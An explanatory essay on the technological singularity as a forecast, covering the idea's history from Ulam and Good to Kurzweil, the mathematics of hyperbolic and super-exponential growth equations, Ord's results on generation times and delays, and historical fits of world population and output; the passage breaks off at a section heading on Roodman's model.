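# The technological singularity as a forecast: models of accelerating growth and how to judge them

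## What "singularity" means in a forecast

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes so fast that ordinary forecasting fails. Most writers who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. They expect machines to do more and more of the research, including research on better machines, so that progress that used to take decades takes months. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed it first, and economists and AI researchers have since built quantitative models of it.

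The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and it has no value at zero. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of gravity give an infinite density. Futurists then borrowed it from both fields and used it in different senses. Some meant growth to infinity, others meant something like a black hole's horizon, past which an outside observer sees nothing, and many simply meant a very large change.

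### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. He gave no date for the conversation, and the wording is his, although later writers often quote it as von Neumann's. The sentence mentions neither AI nor a rate of growth. In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity, so the remark, read strictly, would mean something closer to "the future is unpredictable" than to "progress becomes infinite". We don't know whether the two men meant it that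 strictly.

Ulam also wrote briefly about von Neumann as a forecaster. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but after it he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once. Ulam likened von Neumann's method to analytic continuation, a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. This is also a fair description of what most singularity forecasters have done since.

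The British statistician I. J. Good connected the idea to AI. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. The famous version of his argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though most writers date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

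The first round of Good's argument follows from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The later rounds also require each machine to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. If each improvement is twice as hard to find as the one before, and each new machine is only slightly cleverer than its designer, machines keep improving, but slowly. Good didn't specify a rate of improvement, though he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

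Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, treated the singularity as a limit on what we can understand. He had written about it in a 1986 novel, but he spread the idea with an essay for a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can try things out in the world, while humans can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. If a mind ran such simulations much faster still, we should expect to understand its actions about as well as animals understand ours. Vinge first noticed the problem among science-fiction writers, whose job is to extrapolate and who had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

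Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress. He thought superhuman intelligence could come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and machines, or improvements to human biology. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what failure would look like, which too few forecasts in this literature do. Computer hardware performance would level off early in the 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and the runaway would never start.

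In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued from trend lines that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to build the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology succeeds, people put more resources into it, which speeds progress further. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it. His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

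From this and similar evidence, Kurzweil concluded that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. His arithmetic is roughly right if one accepts the premise, since doubling every decade yields about 15,000 years of progress in a century, and he thought the acceleration itself was speeding up. The premise is much harder to accept, because overall progress, unlike computing speed per dollar, has no agreed unit, and the 49 machines are no evidence about medicine or housing.

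### Four claims under one name

By the late 2000s, the word "singularity" had many meanings. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine in the literature: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon to prediction, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis of complexity, an inflexion point at which growth begins to slow, and infinite progress in finite time. Many authors use several at once, and Sandberg includes Vinge among them. Some critics wanted to drop the term.

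In forecasts, "singularity" can refer to four different claims: that change is accelerating, that AI will improve AI in a self-reinforcing loop, that nobody can predict events past some point, and that some quantity follows an equation whose solution reaches infinity at a definite date. Accepting one of these claims doesn't require accepting the others, although they often appear together, and some people have held one while rejecting another.

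Kurzweil is the person most readers associate with the word "singularity". In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he forecasts accelerating growth but rejects infinite growth in three places. In the opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, he writes that growth rates will look vertical but "will still be finite". In the *Epilogue* he gives a ceiling of about 10<sup>90</sup> calculations per second for the whole universe. In an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he works through equations that do reach infinity and sets them aside, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy. He prefers double-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially but the quantity stays finite at every date. Sandberg has reservations about Kurzweil's basic model, which lets spending on computers grow at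 its own steady rate. If the growth of knowledge also raised that spending, as seems natural, the equation would reach infinity, so the finite result depends partly on a modelling choice.

Kurzweil also disagreed with Vinge about prediction. Both expected machines far more intelligent than people, and Vinge inferred from this that human models would fail. Kurzweil replied that we have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity, and he made many such statements.

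A forecast that machines will overtake people doesn't have to assume that progress accelerates. Sandberg formalizes a sketch by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year from a very low start. People are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence far below their own, so for a long time they see hardly any progress. When the machines then cross the narrow range between a dull human and a brilliant one, it looks like a leap, even though they are still improving at the same pace.

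*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the self-reinforcing loop of AI improving AI can produce growth that is faster than any exponential but does not become infinite at any date. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is unsure whether anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg similarly judged that "few, if any" hold infinite progress to be plausible. The common argument that the singularity is nonsense because nothing physical becomes infinite therefore rebuts a claim that almost nobody makes.

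Prediction can also fail without runaway technology or superintelligence. Sandberg describes a simple market model by Hamacher in which supply and demand set prices in turn. For some settings the prices become chaotic, so a tiny error about today's state grows exponentially and forecasts are worthless beyond a certain distance, which is a prediction horizon in the strict sense.

### Growth rates, doubling times and an economic singularity

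Economists have a version of the idea called an economic singularity, which is a lasting jump in the growth of output. It does not require superhuman minds or infinities. Economists usually measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and add up the countries' figures to get world output. They adjust GDP for inflation so that rising prices do not count as growth.

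The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years, so output growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. This estimate is too low at high rates, which require the exact formula, ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where *g* is the growth rate as a decimal.

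| Growth per year | Doubling time | An output of 100, ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 122 |
| 4% | 18 years | 148 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 259 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |
| 100% | 1 year | 102,400 |

Every row of the table shows exponential growth, in which the percentage stays the same and so every doubling takes equally long. On ordinary axes, any exponential looks gentle and then explosive, but the year in which it seems to bend depends on how the vertical axis is scaled. The bend is therefore not a stage in the growth itself, though Kurzweil calls it "the knee of the curve" and treats it as a stage that technology is about to reach. To show that growth is accelerating in the sense that matters for these forecasts, one has to show that the percentage is rising and the doubling times are getting shorter.

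The change in growth must also be lasting. If an economy grows by 20% in one year and then returns to 2%, its output has jumped but its growth rate has not lastingly changed. If growth rises from 2% to 10% and stays there, that is an economic singularity, even though output is finite in every year. According to Sandberg's summary, the economist Robin Hanson fits world output over human history with three eras of roughly steady growth (hunting, farming and industry), and each new era grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If this is right, there have already been two economic singularities, both before computers existed.

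The remaining term is elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If 10% more researchers produce 5% more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is about 0.5. Elasticities are important in growth models because they determine whether success makes further success easier. Suppose a stock of 100 useful ideas yields 2 new ones a year, which is 2% growth, and the stock then doubles to 200. If the elasticity of the yield with respect to the stock is 1, the yield doubles to 4 a year and growth stays at 2%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the yield rises only to about 2.8 and growth slows to 1.4%. With an elasticity of 2, the yield quadruples to 8 and growth rises to 4%. Elasticities above 1 occur in real data. A study of cities that Sandberg reviews found that measures of wealth creation and innovation rise more than in proportion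 to a city's population, while infrastructure rises less than in proportion. The city data can't establish whether the same holds for the research that improves AI.

### The word in 2026

In 2026 the heads of technology companies began to describe the singularity as already under way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now in the singularity", and Elon Musk made the same claim that month. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, dated the start of the singularity to 1 January. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and said humanity was in the "foothills".

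It is hard to know what would show any of them to be wrong. Altman added that the transition was part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. A literal exponential grows by the same percentage every year, so it gives no reason to pick July 2026 as the moment of transition. Presumably he meant more loosely that AI has become very capable and is improving fast. That may well be true, but it is not one of the four claims.

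Researchers who build models tend to use the word more strictly. Ord uses it only for a property of an equation, that its curve goes to infinity at a particular time, and remarks on the "almost mystical undertone" of its wider use. Economists who study the same feedback loops often write about "explosive growth" instead, meaning output growth far above anything on record, with 30% a year as a common threshold. People who survey experts have mostly asked when AI will match human abilities, a different event that could happen years before a singularity in any sense, or without one.

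The evidence needed to judge a forecast of a singularity by 2045, such as the one Kurzweil made in 2005, depends on what the forecaster means by the word. For an economic singularity, statistics offices will publish the figures that settle the question. Testing a forecast of accelerating change requires a named quantity and a record of its doubling times. The claim about AI improving AI needs evidence from inside the research process, and Sandberg doubts that long historical series of growth can count for or against it. A prediction horizon is harder to test, because a forecaster who says that forecasts will fail has told us very little about what to look for. The physicist Theodore Modis uses "singularity" for the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, so in his sense a singularity in 2045 would be the year progress began to slow down. If the forecast is a curve that reaches infinity in 2045,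 a critic can only compare the equation's values for earlier years with the recorded ones, since nobody will ever record an infinite output.

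## When an equation of growth reaches infinity

A growth equation relates the speed at which a quantity rises to the level it has already reached. Many models of the singularity start from this one or reduce to it:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*<sup>1+ε</sup>

*A* is whatever is growing, such as the efficiency of AI software or the output of an economy, and d*A*/d*t* is the amount it gains per unit of time. The constant *c* sets the pace, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly growth feeds back into further growth. The exponent 1 + ε is the elasticity of the gain with respect to *A*. The proportional growth rate is therefore *cA*<sup>ε</sup>, which rises with *A* when ε is above zero, stays constant when ε is zero, and falls as *A* rises when ε is below zero.

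Let *A*<sub>0</sub> be today's level and *g* today's growth rate, which equals *cA*<sub>0</sub><sup>ε</sup>. Here *g* is a continuous rate, so 0.693 a year (the natural logarithm of 2) doubles a quantity in exactly one year if the rate holds. To solve the equation, move every *A* to the left, which gives *A*<sup>−(1+ε)</sup> d*A* = *c* d*t*, and integrate both sides from today onward. For any ε other than zero, the result is

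*A*(*t*) = *A*<sub>0</sub>(1 − ε*gt*)<sup>−1/ε</sup>

When ε is zero, the solution is the ordinary exponential, *A*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gt*</sup>. When ε is negative, the minus sign inside the bracket becomes a plus, so the quantity keeps growing but never reaches infinity in finite time, and its percentage growth rate falls toward zero. With ε = −1 the quantity rises in a straight line, and with ε = −½ it rises roughly as the square of time.

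A positive ε makes the bracket shrink as time passes. It reaches zero when ε*gt* = 1, and a number close to zero raised to a negative power is enormous. So *A* passes every finite level before

*t*\* = 1/(ε*g*)

and this is the blow-up date. Growth of this kind is hyperbolic. The doubling times show how infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite period. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>ε</sup>, so the next doubling takes only 2<sup>−ε</sup> times as long. With ε = 1, every doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the lengths add up to a finite total in the same way that 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2.

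### How the exponent moves the date

Suppose a quantity is now growing at a rate that would double it in a year, so *g* = 0.693. The blow-up date then depends only on ε:

| ε | First doubling takes | Size after 1 year (now = 1) | Size after 5 years | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 years | 3.26 | already past blow-up | 1.4 years |
| 0.1 | 0.97 years | 2.05 | 70 | 14 years |
| 0.01 | 0.997 years | 2.005 | 34 | 144 years |
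| 0 | 1 year | 2 | 32 | never |

Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 delays the blow-up date by 130 years, but after the first year the two quantities differ by only about 2%. An error of that size in measuring *A* would hide the difference. After five years they differ by a factor of two, which is much easier to see, but by then a third of the time to the earlier blow-up date has passed.

The time to blow-up also depends on the growth rate and how it is defined. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses ε = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months as an illustration for AI software, though current estimates for AI research don't settle whether ε is above zero. If 4.5 months describes today's rate of growth, the blow-up comes after 16.65 months. If it is the time the next doubling will take, with growth speeding up along the way, today's rate must be lower and the blow-up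 comes after 19 months. A forecast that reports only "a doubling time of 4.5 months" doesn't specify which definition it uses, and the choice shifts the blow-up by more than two months.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised by how little feedback is needed for growth to reach infinity in a model. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), he assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in an idealised version of Moore's law, the long-run exponential improvement of computer chips. If computers instead produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then their speed reaches infinity at a definite date.

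Moravec thought his assumption too optimistic, because much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to its effect. He tried several weaker versions, and most still produced a blow-up. When he made computer speed merely proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential and there was no blow-up. When he made both the number of computers and the power of each one proportional to knowledge, total computing power rose as the square of knowledge, and the blow-up returned. He couldn't solve the equations between those two cases, and he guessed that they produced some uncomputably fast kind of growth.

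*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) uses the exponent (*n* + 1)/*n* and sets the starting level and growth rate to 1. The blow-up then comes at time *n*, which matches the formula 1/(ε*g*) with ε = 1/*n* and *g* = 1. The blow-up comes later as the exponent approaches 1, and it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

### Faster than exponential, with no blow-up date

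When d*A*/d*t* is a power of *A*, any growth faster than exponential blows up, meaning that *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. But economists and AI researchers mostly use powers for convenience, so Ord replaces the power with an arbitrary function, d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), and asks which functions lead to a blow-up.

His answer needs only one step. When *A* is rising at speed *f*(*A*), a small gain d*A* takes a time d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from today's level to infinity gives

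*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*<sub>0</sub> to ∞

If the integral is finite, its value is the blow-up date; otherwise there is no blow-up. The function also has to stay positive as *A* rises, since otherwise *A* stops growing at some level. For *cA*<sup>1+ε</sup>, the integral is again 1/(ε*g*) when ε is positive, and it is infinite when ε is zero or negative.

If *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, using natural logarithms, the growth rate is log *A*, which rises forever, so the growth is super-exponential. But the time needed to reach a level *A* is log(log *A*) minus a constant, which has no upper limit, so *A* never becomes infinite. The solution is a double exponential, the kind of growth that Kurzweil preferred. A quantity that starts at 2.7 passes 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 500 million after three, and takes about 5.4 units to reach 10<sup>100</sup>.

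A small change in the equation can determine whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Multiplying by a further factor of log(log *A*) gives a triple exponential, which has no blow-up date, and continuing the series with more deeply nested logarithms doesn't produce one either. But squaring the logarithm, so that *f*(*A*) = *A*(log *A*)<sup>2</sup>, produces a blow-up. Moravec found the same pattern in 2003 by trying slightly different equations one after another in a mathematics program.

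Ord offers one way real research might follow *A* log *A*. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Their total contribution is then proportional to *A* log *A*. Ord doesn't put much weight on this, since growth could easily leave such a narrow zone if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate each other's work. As long as feedback is instantaneous, I think he is right to treat it as little more than a curiosity.

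Data alone cannot establish that a quantity will blow up, because the integral depends on *f* at every level up to infinity and measurements cover only a finite range. *f* could look like *A*<sup>2</sup> at every level measured so far and then flatten, or it could grow slowly and then steepen. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, *A* follows *e*<sup>0.05*t*²</sup>, with *t* in months. It rises about 1,300-fold in the first year but is finite at every date, although many people would see a hyperbola in the first three months' figures.

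### Feedback in rounds

All these equations treat feedback as instantaneous, so that even the smallest gain in *A* immediately speeds up the next. AI development works in steps. A company trains a model, its staff and the model work on a successor, and the successor helps only when it is ready. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart also happens in steps, but a continuous equation describes the howl well enough because each step lasts only about a tenth of a second, whereas some steps in AI development take months or years.

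Ord calls the duration of one round the generation time. Suppose first that every round takes the same time, and that *A* gains *f*(*A*) in each. Only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so *A* stays finite whatever *f* is. With *f*(*A*) = *A*<sup>2</sup> and a start at 2, the sequence runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and exceeds three million after the fourth round. If a round takes a year, the continuous equation with the same *f* reaches infinity after six months, halfway through the first round. The doubling time in the stepwise version still shrinks toward zero, so a shrinking doubling time doesn't prove that a blow-up is coming.

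Reaching infinity at a definite date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date. Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity at a definite date if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and *A* would pass every finite level if the rounds went on forever. The condition on *A* is easy to meet, because adding the same amount in every round is enough. The condition on time is much harder to meet. Generation times that halve each round have a finite sum, but the sum of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit, even though these times also shrink toward zero.

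The standard example, given here in Ord's simplified form, comes from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory. Suppose AI systems do all the work of improving computer chips, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + … is 4, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. On this schedule, the tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. Very fast AI researchers might conceivably do their thinking in two minutes, but someone would also have to build the chips in that time.

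*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) presents the original version, which is continuous and includes money. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when the computer science community consists only of humans, and that this rate rises in proportion to the community's size as machines join it. A constant yearly budget buys the machines. If one year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human community at starting prices, he calculated that the community would become infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing, and the budget matters mainly at the start.

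A process with no mathematical singularity can be more alarming than one that has a singularity under Ord's theorem. Suppose the first round takes one year in each of two cases he uses to show how sharp the theorem is. In one case, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. Starting from 1, *A* has 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years, but there is no blow-up date because the generation times have no finite sum. In the other case, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. The blow-up date is about a century away, and a year before it *A* has risen by only about 460.

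The theorem does identify a quantity worth measuring, the length of each round. AI companies know this length, and Ord suggests that governments or others might require them to report it, especially for pretraining (the long first stage of training a large model) and the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Why a fixed delay prevents a blow-up

The same reasoning works in continuous time. Suppose an improvement in AI begins to help research only after a delay of three months, while people test and deploy it. Progress over the next three months then depends on systems that already exist, and their abilities are finite, so *A* is still finite three months from now. Progress over the following three months depends on what exists by then, which is also finite, and so on for each later period. A shorter delay means more of these periods before any given date, but still a finite number.

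Li and colleagues prove this for a more realistic equation, in which only part of the feedback is late:

d*A*/d*t* = *c A*(*t*)<sup>1−β</sup> [*kA*(*t* − *D*)]<sup>λ</sup>

The bracket is the research labour supplied by AI systems, which reflects their capability a time *D* ago because deployment takes that long. The other factor describes how productive that labour is at today's frontier. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour raises research output, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Without the delay, the powers of *A* combine into *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>, so ε = λ − β and a blow-up occurs whenever λ is larger than β. Any delay prevents the blow-up, however small *D* is and however large λ is, because the undelayed part of the feedback has an exponent below 1, which is too small to reach infinity by itself.

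Growth in the delayed model can still be extremely fast. When λ is larger than β, the logarithm of *A* is eventually multiplied by about λ/β during each delay. That ratio is the returns parameter *r*, which is above 1 exactly when ε is above 0. For a delay of three months and *r* = 1.386, Li and colleagues calculate that log *A* doubles about every 6.4 months, so the number of digits needed to write *A* doubles roughly twice a year.

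The proof does not cover systems that also have instantaneous feedback. If part of the loop has no delay and an exponent above 1, that part alone is enough for a blow-up, however slow the other parts are. A blow-up is also possible if the delay shrinks toward zero fast enough. Someone defending the prediction of infinite growth could therefore point to fast feedback loops, some of which exist. The delays Ord gives range from decades for a successor to today's chip-printing machines, to months for better pretraining, to seconds for an AI system that rewrites its own scaffold (the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and instructions).

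He replies that the fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. A fixed model that keeps rewriting its scaffold will probably find some gains and then run out of them, unless someone also improves the model. This is an engineering judgement that he doesn't prove, but it seems sound to me. No physical process takes zero time, so I think delay is close to decisive as an argument against growth reaching infinity, though it is a weak argument against very fast growth.

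### How far the equation holds

Solomonoff wrote in 1985 that when infinities like his occur in science, they usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, which had repeatedly required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high" but forecast that the scientific community would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. Li and colleagues took their basic equation from a 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, who also treat the infinity as the point where the model fails.

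(There is an exception for some ways of measuring. An average time between errors becomes infinite when a system stops making errors, which breaks no law of physics.)

The model can fail in two ways. One is a ceiling on *A*. Ord lists several candidates, including the best possible silicon chip, the best that a neural network can do with a given amount of computing, and training data that lack the information needed for some skills. Growth could also stop far below all of these because of some limitation in the AI system that started the process. Modelers usually add a ceiling to a growth equation by subtracting a term that is negligible at first and large later. This turns an exponential into a logistic, or S-shaped, curve, and the same method works for a hyperbola.

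The other possibility, which Ord thinks particularly likely, is that the generation time has a minimum. If no doubling in Solomonoff's series can take less than a month, the first five still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, which makes computers 32 times faster after almost four years. The sixth would otherwise take about three weeks, but it takes a month, as does every doubling after it. From then on growth is only exponential, though at a rate of 4,096-fold a year.

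Ord combines the floor on generation time and the ceiling on *A* into a sequence of phases. At first, people do the research and *A* grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time is near its floor, *A* grows exponentially again, but much faster than before. Finally, *A* approaches its ceiling and levels off. The sequence assumes that each round improves *A* by a constant proportion. If each round adds only a constant amount, growth in the fast phase is linear instead. Nobody has data on the later phases, so the sequence rests on reasoning about which limit would take effect first.

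Hyperbolic models can be useful even though such limits are certain. Critics sometimes dismiss the models because of the limits, but modellers rightly reply that the same objection would rule out exponentials. Bacteria in a dish do not multiply forever, yet an exponential describes their first hours very well. In the example with the one-month floor, growth up to the fifth doubling is identical to growth on the way to infinity, and somebody who had assumed a constant doubling time of two years would have been badly wrong long before the floor mattered. Ord adds that a hyperbola might hold only for a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities, because so much of the rise happens quickly. If it fits that range better than equally simple curves do and explains why growth is speeding up, it is a useful model.

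I find this convincing as a defence of the equation, but it makes the blow-up date less useful. If the model is going to fail before *t*\*, the useful forecast is when *A* will reach some level at which the model still holds. In the earlier example of a quantity now growing at a rate that would double it in a year, a thousandfold rise takes 9.6 years with ε = 0.01 and 7.2 years with ε = 0.1, compared with 10 years for an exponential. The blow-up dates for those two values of ε are 130 years apart, but the thousandfold dates are less than two and a half years apart. When the feedback is this weak, the blow-up date mostly reflects how the equation behaves at levels where nobody expects it to hold. With ε = 1, the thousandfold rise comes about half a day before the blow-up, so for feedback that strong the blow-up date is a fair approximation to the date of any large change.

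An equation that never reaches infinity can still grow faster, over any range that matters, than one that does. Moravec's double exponential, scaled to the same growth rate today, rises a thousandfold in 3 years and a millionfold in 3.9. The hyperbola with ε = 0.1, which does reach infinity, takes 10.8 years to rise a millionfold. Faster progress could also matter a great deal even if the shape of the growth curve stayed the same. Ord points out that if automation only made AI research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

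## Fitting a singularity to the history of population and output

Whether a growth equation has a blow-up date depends on the exponent ε, and researchers have long tried to measure ε from human history. They collect figures for population or output for as many past dates as they can, check how the growth rate changed as the total rose, and fit a curve. The first well-known fit gave a blow-up date of Friday, 13 November 2026. As of early October 2026, that date is five weeks away and the world population is a little over eight billion.

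### The formula of 1960

Biologists usually let the growth rate of an animal population fall as its numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people might be different. People can communicate, so a larger population can form a better coalition against nature, and its growth rate may rise with its size. The three authors, who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their best fit was

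*N* = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This is a hyperbola with ε = 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. The typical error over two thousand years was about 7%.

The date 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026. The authors put the uncertainty at 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke, but they were serious about population control. They argued that technology had always kept pace with population and would continue to, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." They proposed cutting the average family to a little over two children. Their forecast held only if population kept growing as it had for two millennia. Two weeks later, Science News ran *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), a headline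 that omitted this condition.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| October 2026 | 1,700 | 8.3 |

World population stayed above the formula's predictions for decades. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still above them in 1994, about halfway from 1960 to the predicted date. But the formula requires growth of 1.7% a year in 1968, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020, whereas actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Someone who checked only the total population would have thought the formula was doing well for a quarter of a century after the growth rate began to fall.

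Von Foerster and his co-authors also claimed that Charlemagne could have used evidence from his own time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. But nobody in Charlemagne's time had estimates of world population, and the ancient figures in the fit are modern reconstructions, so the claim is weaker evidence of a robust trend than it sounds.

### More people, more ideas, more people

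The coalition idea doesn't explain how a larger population produces faster growth. The economist Michael Kremer gave the standard explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, and that everyone else can then use it. A world with twice as many people therefore has twice as many ideas, and its technology improves twice as fast. Better technology produces more food. For most of history, as Thomas Malthus argued, people with more food had more children, until income per person fell back to subsistence. The larger population then had more ideas, and the cycle repeated.

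In the simplest version, output is *AP*<sup>α</sup>, where *A* is technology, *P* is population, and α is below 1 because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the last. If income per person, *AP*<sup>α−1</sup>, always returns to subsistence, *P* must be proportional to *A*<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>. With α = 2/3, for example, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. Ideas come from people, so suppose technology grows at the rate *gP*, where *g* is a constant. Population must then grow at the rate *gP*/(1 − α), which is proportional to *P*. This gives ε = 1, almost the value that von Foerster and his co-authors got by fitting a curve.

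Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back a million years and found that growth between one date and the next was faster when the starting population was larger. Using his figures up to 1960, he estimated ε at 1.22 with a standard error of 0.11 (reported in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*).

Kremer's other test compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further, and by about 1500 their technology did rank in order of size. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had cities and farming, Australians lived by hunting and gathering, Tasmanians had a simpler set of tools, and the people of Flinders Island had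 died out.

The comparison between regions is better evidence for the mechanism than the world totals, because it doesn't depend on guesses about the population in 5000 BCE. But there are only five cases, and the regions differed in much besides size, including which plants and animals people could domesticate. Another objection is that invention has clustered in particular places and periods, such as ancient Greece, Song China, Renaissance Italy and industrial England, while much larger populations invented little. Kremer's model can still hold if larger populations invent more on average over millennia, but it is a poor guide to any single century.

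The assumption of subsistence income also becomes less accurate closer to the present. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) replaces it with a surplus above subsistence. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world income per person in the year 1 at about $444 in 1990 dollars, against a subsistence level of $400. If the surplus per person rises in proportion to population, the total surplus rises as the square of population, so output also grows hyperbolically, and more steeply than population. The relation fits the years from 1 to 1973 well, but ending in 1973 helps the fit a good deal, because population stopped following the hyperbola in the decades after.

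More food stopped leading to more people. World fertility fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in 2015–20. One common explanation is that advancing technology made schooling more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. This was roughly the remedy the 1960 paper had proposed, but families adopted it mostly without the control mechanism the paper called for. Even if they had not chosen smaller families, population could not have followed the curve to the end, because people can only have and raise children so fast.

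Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the same break prevented an economic singularity. The world economy's doubling time had been shrinking for millennia but stopped around 1960. Drawing on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he argues that economic growth depends on ideas and ideas depend on people, so when population stopped accelerating, the economy did too. He says population left its hyperbola in 1961, which is too early for total population, but his explanation doesn't depend on the exact year.

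Davidson (2021) takes a similar view in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. World output has grown faster and faster over 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading countries has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. Both facts make sense if rising output used to lead to population growth and then stopped doing so.

### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

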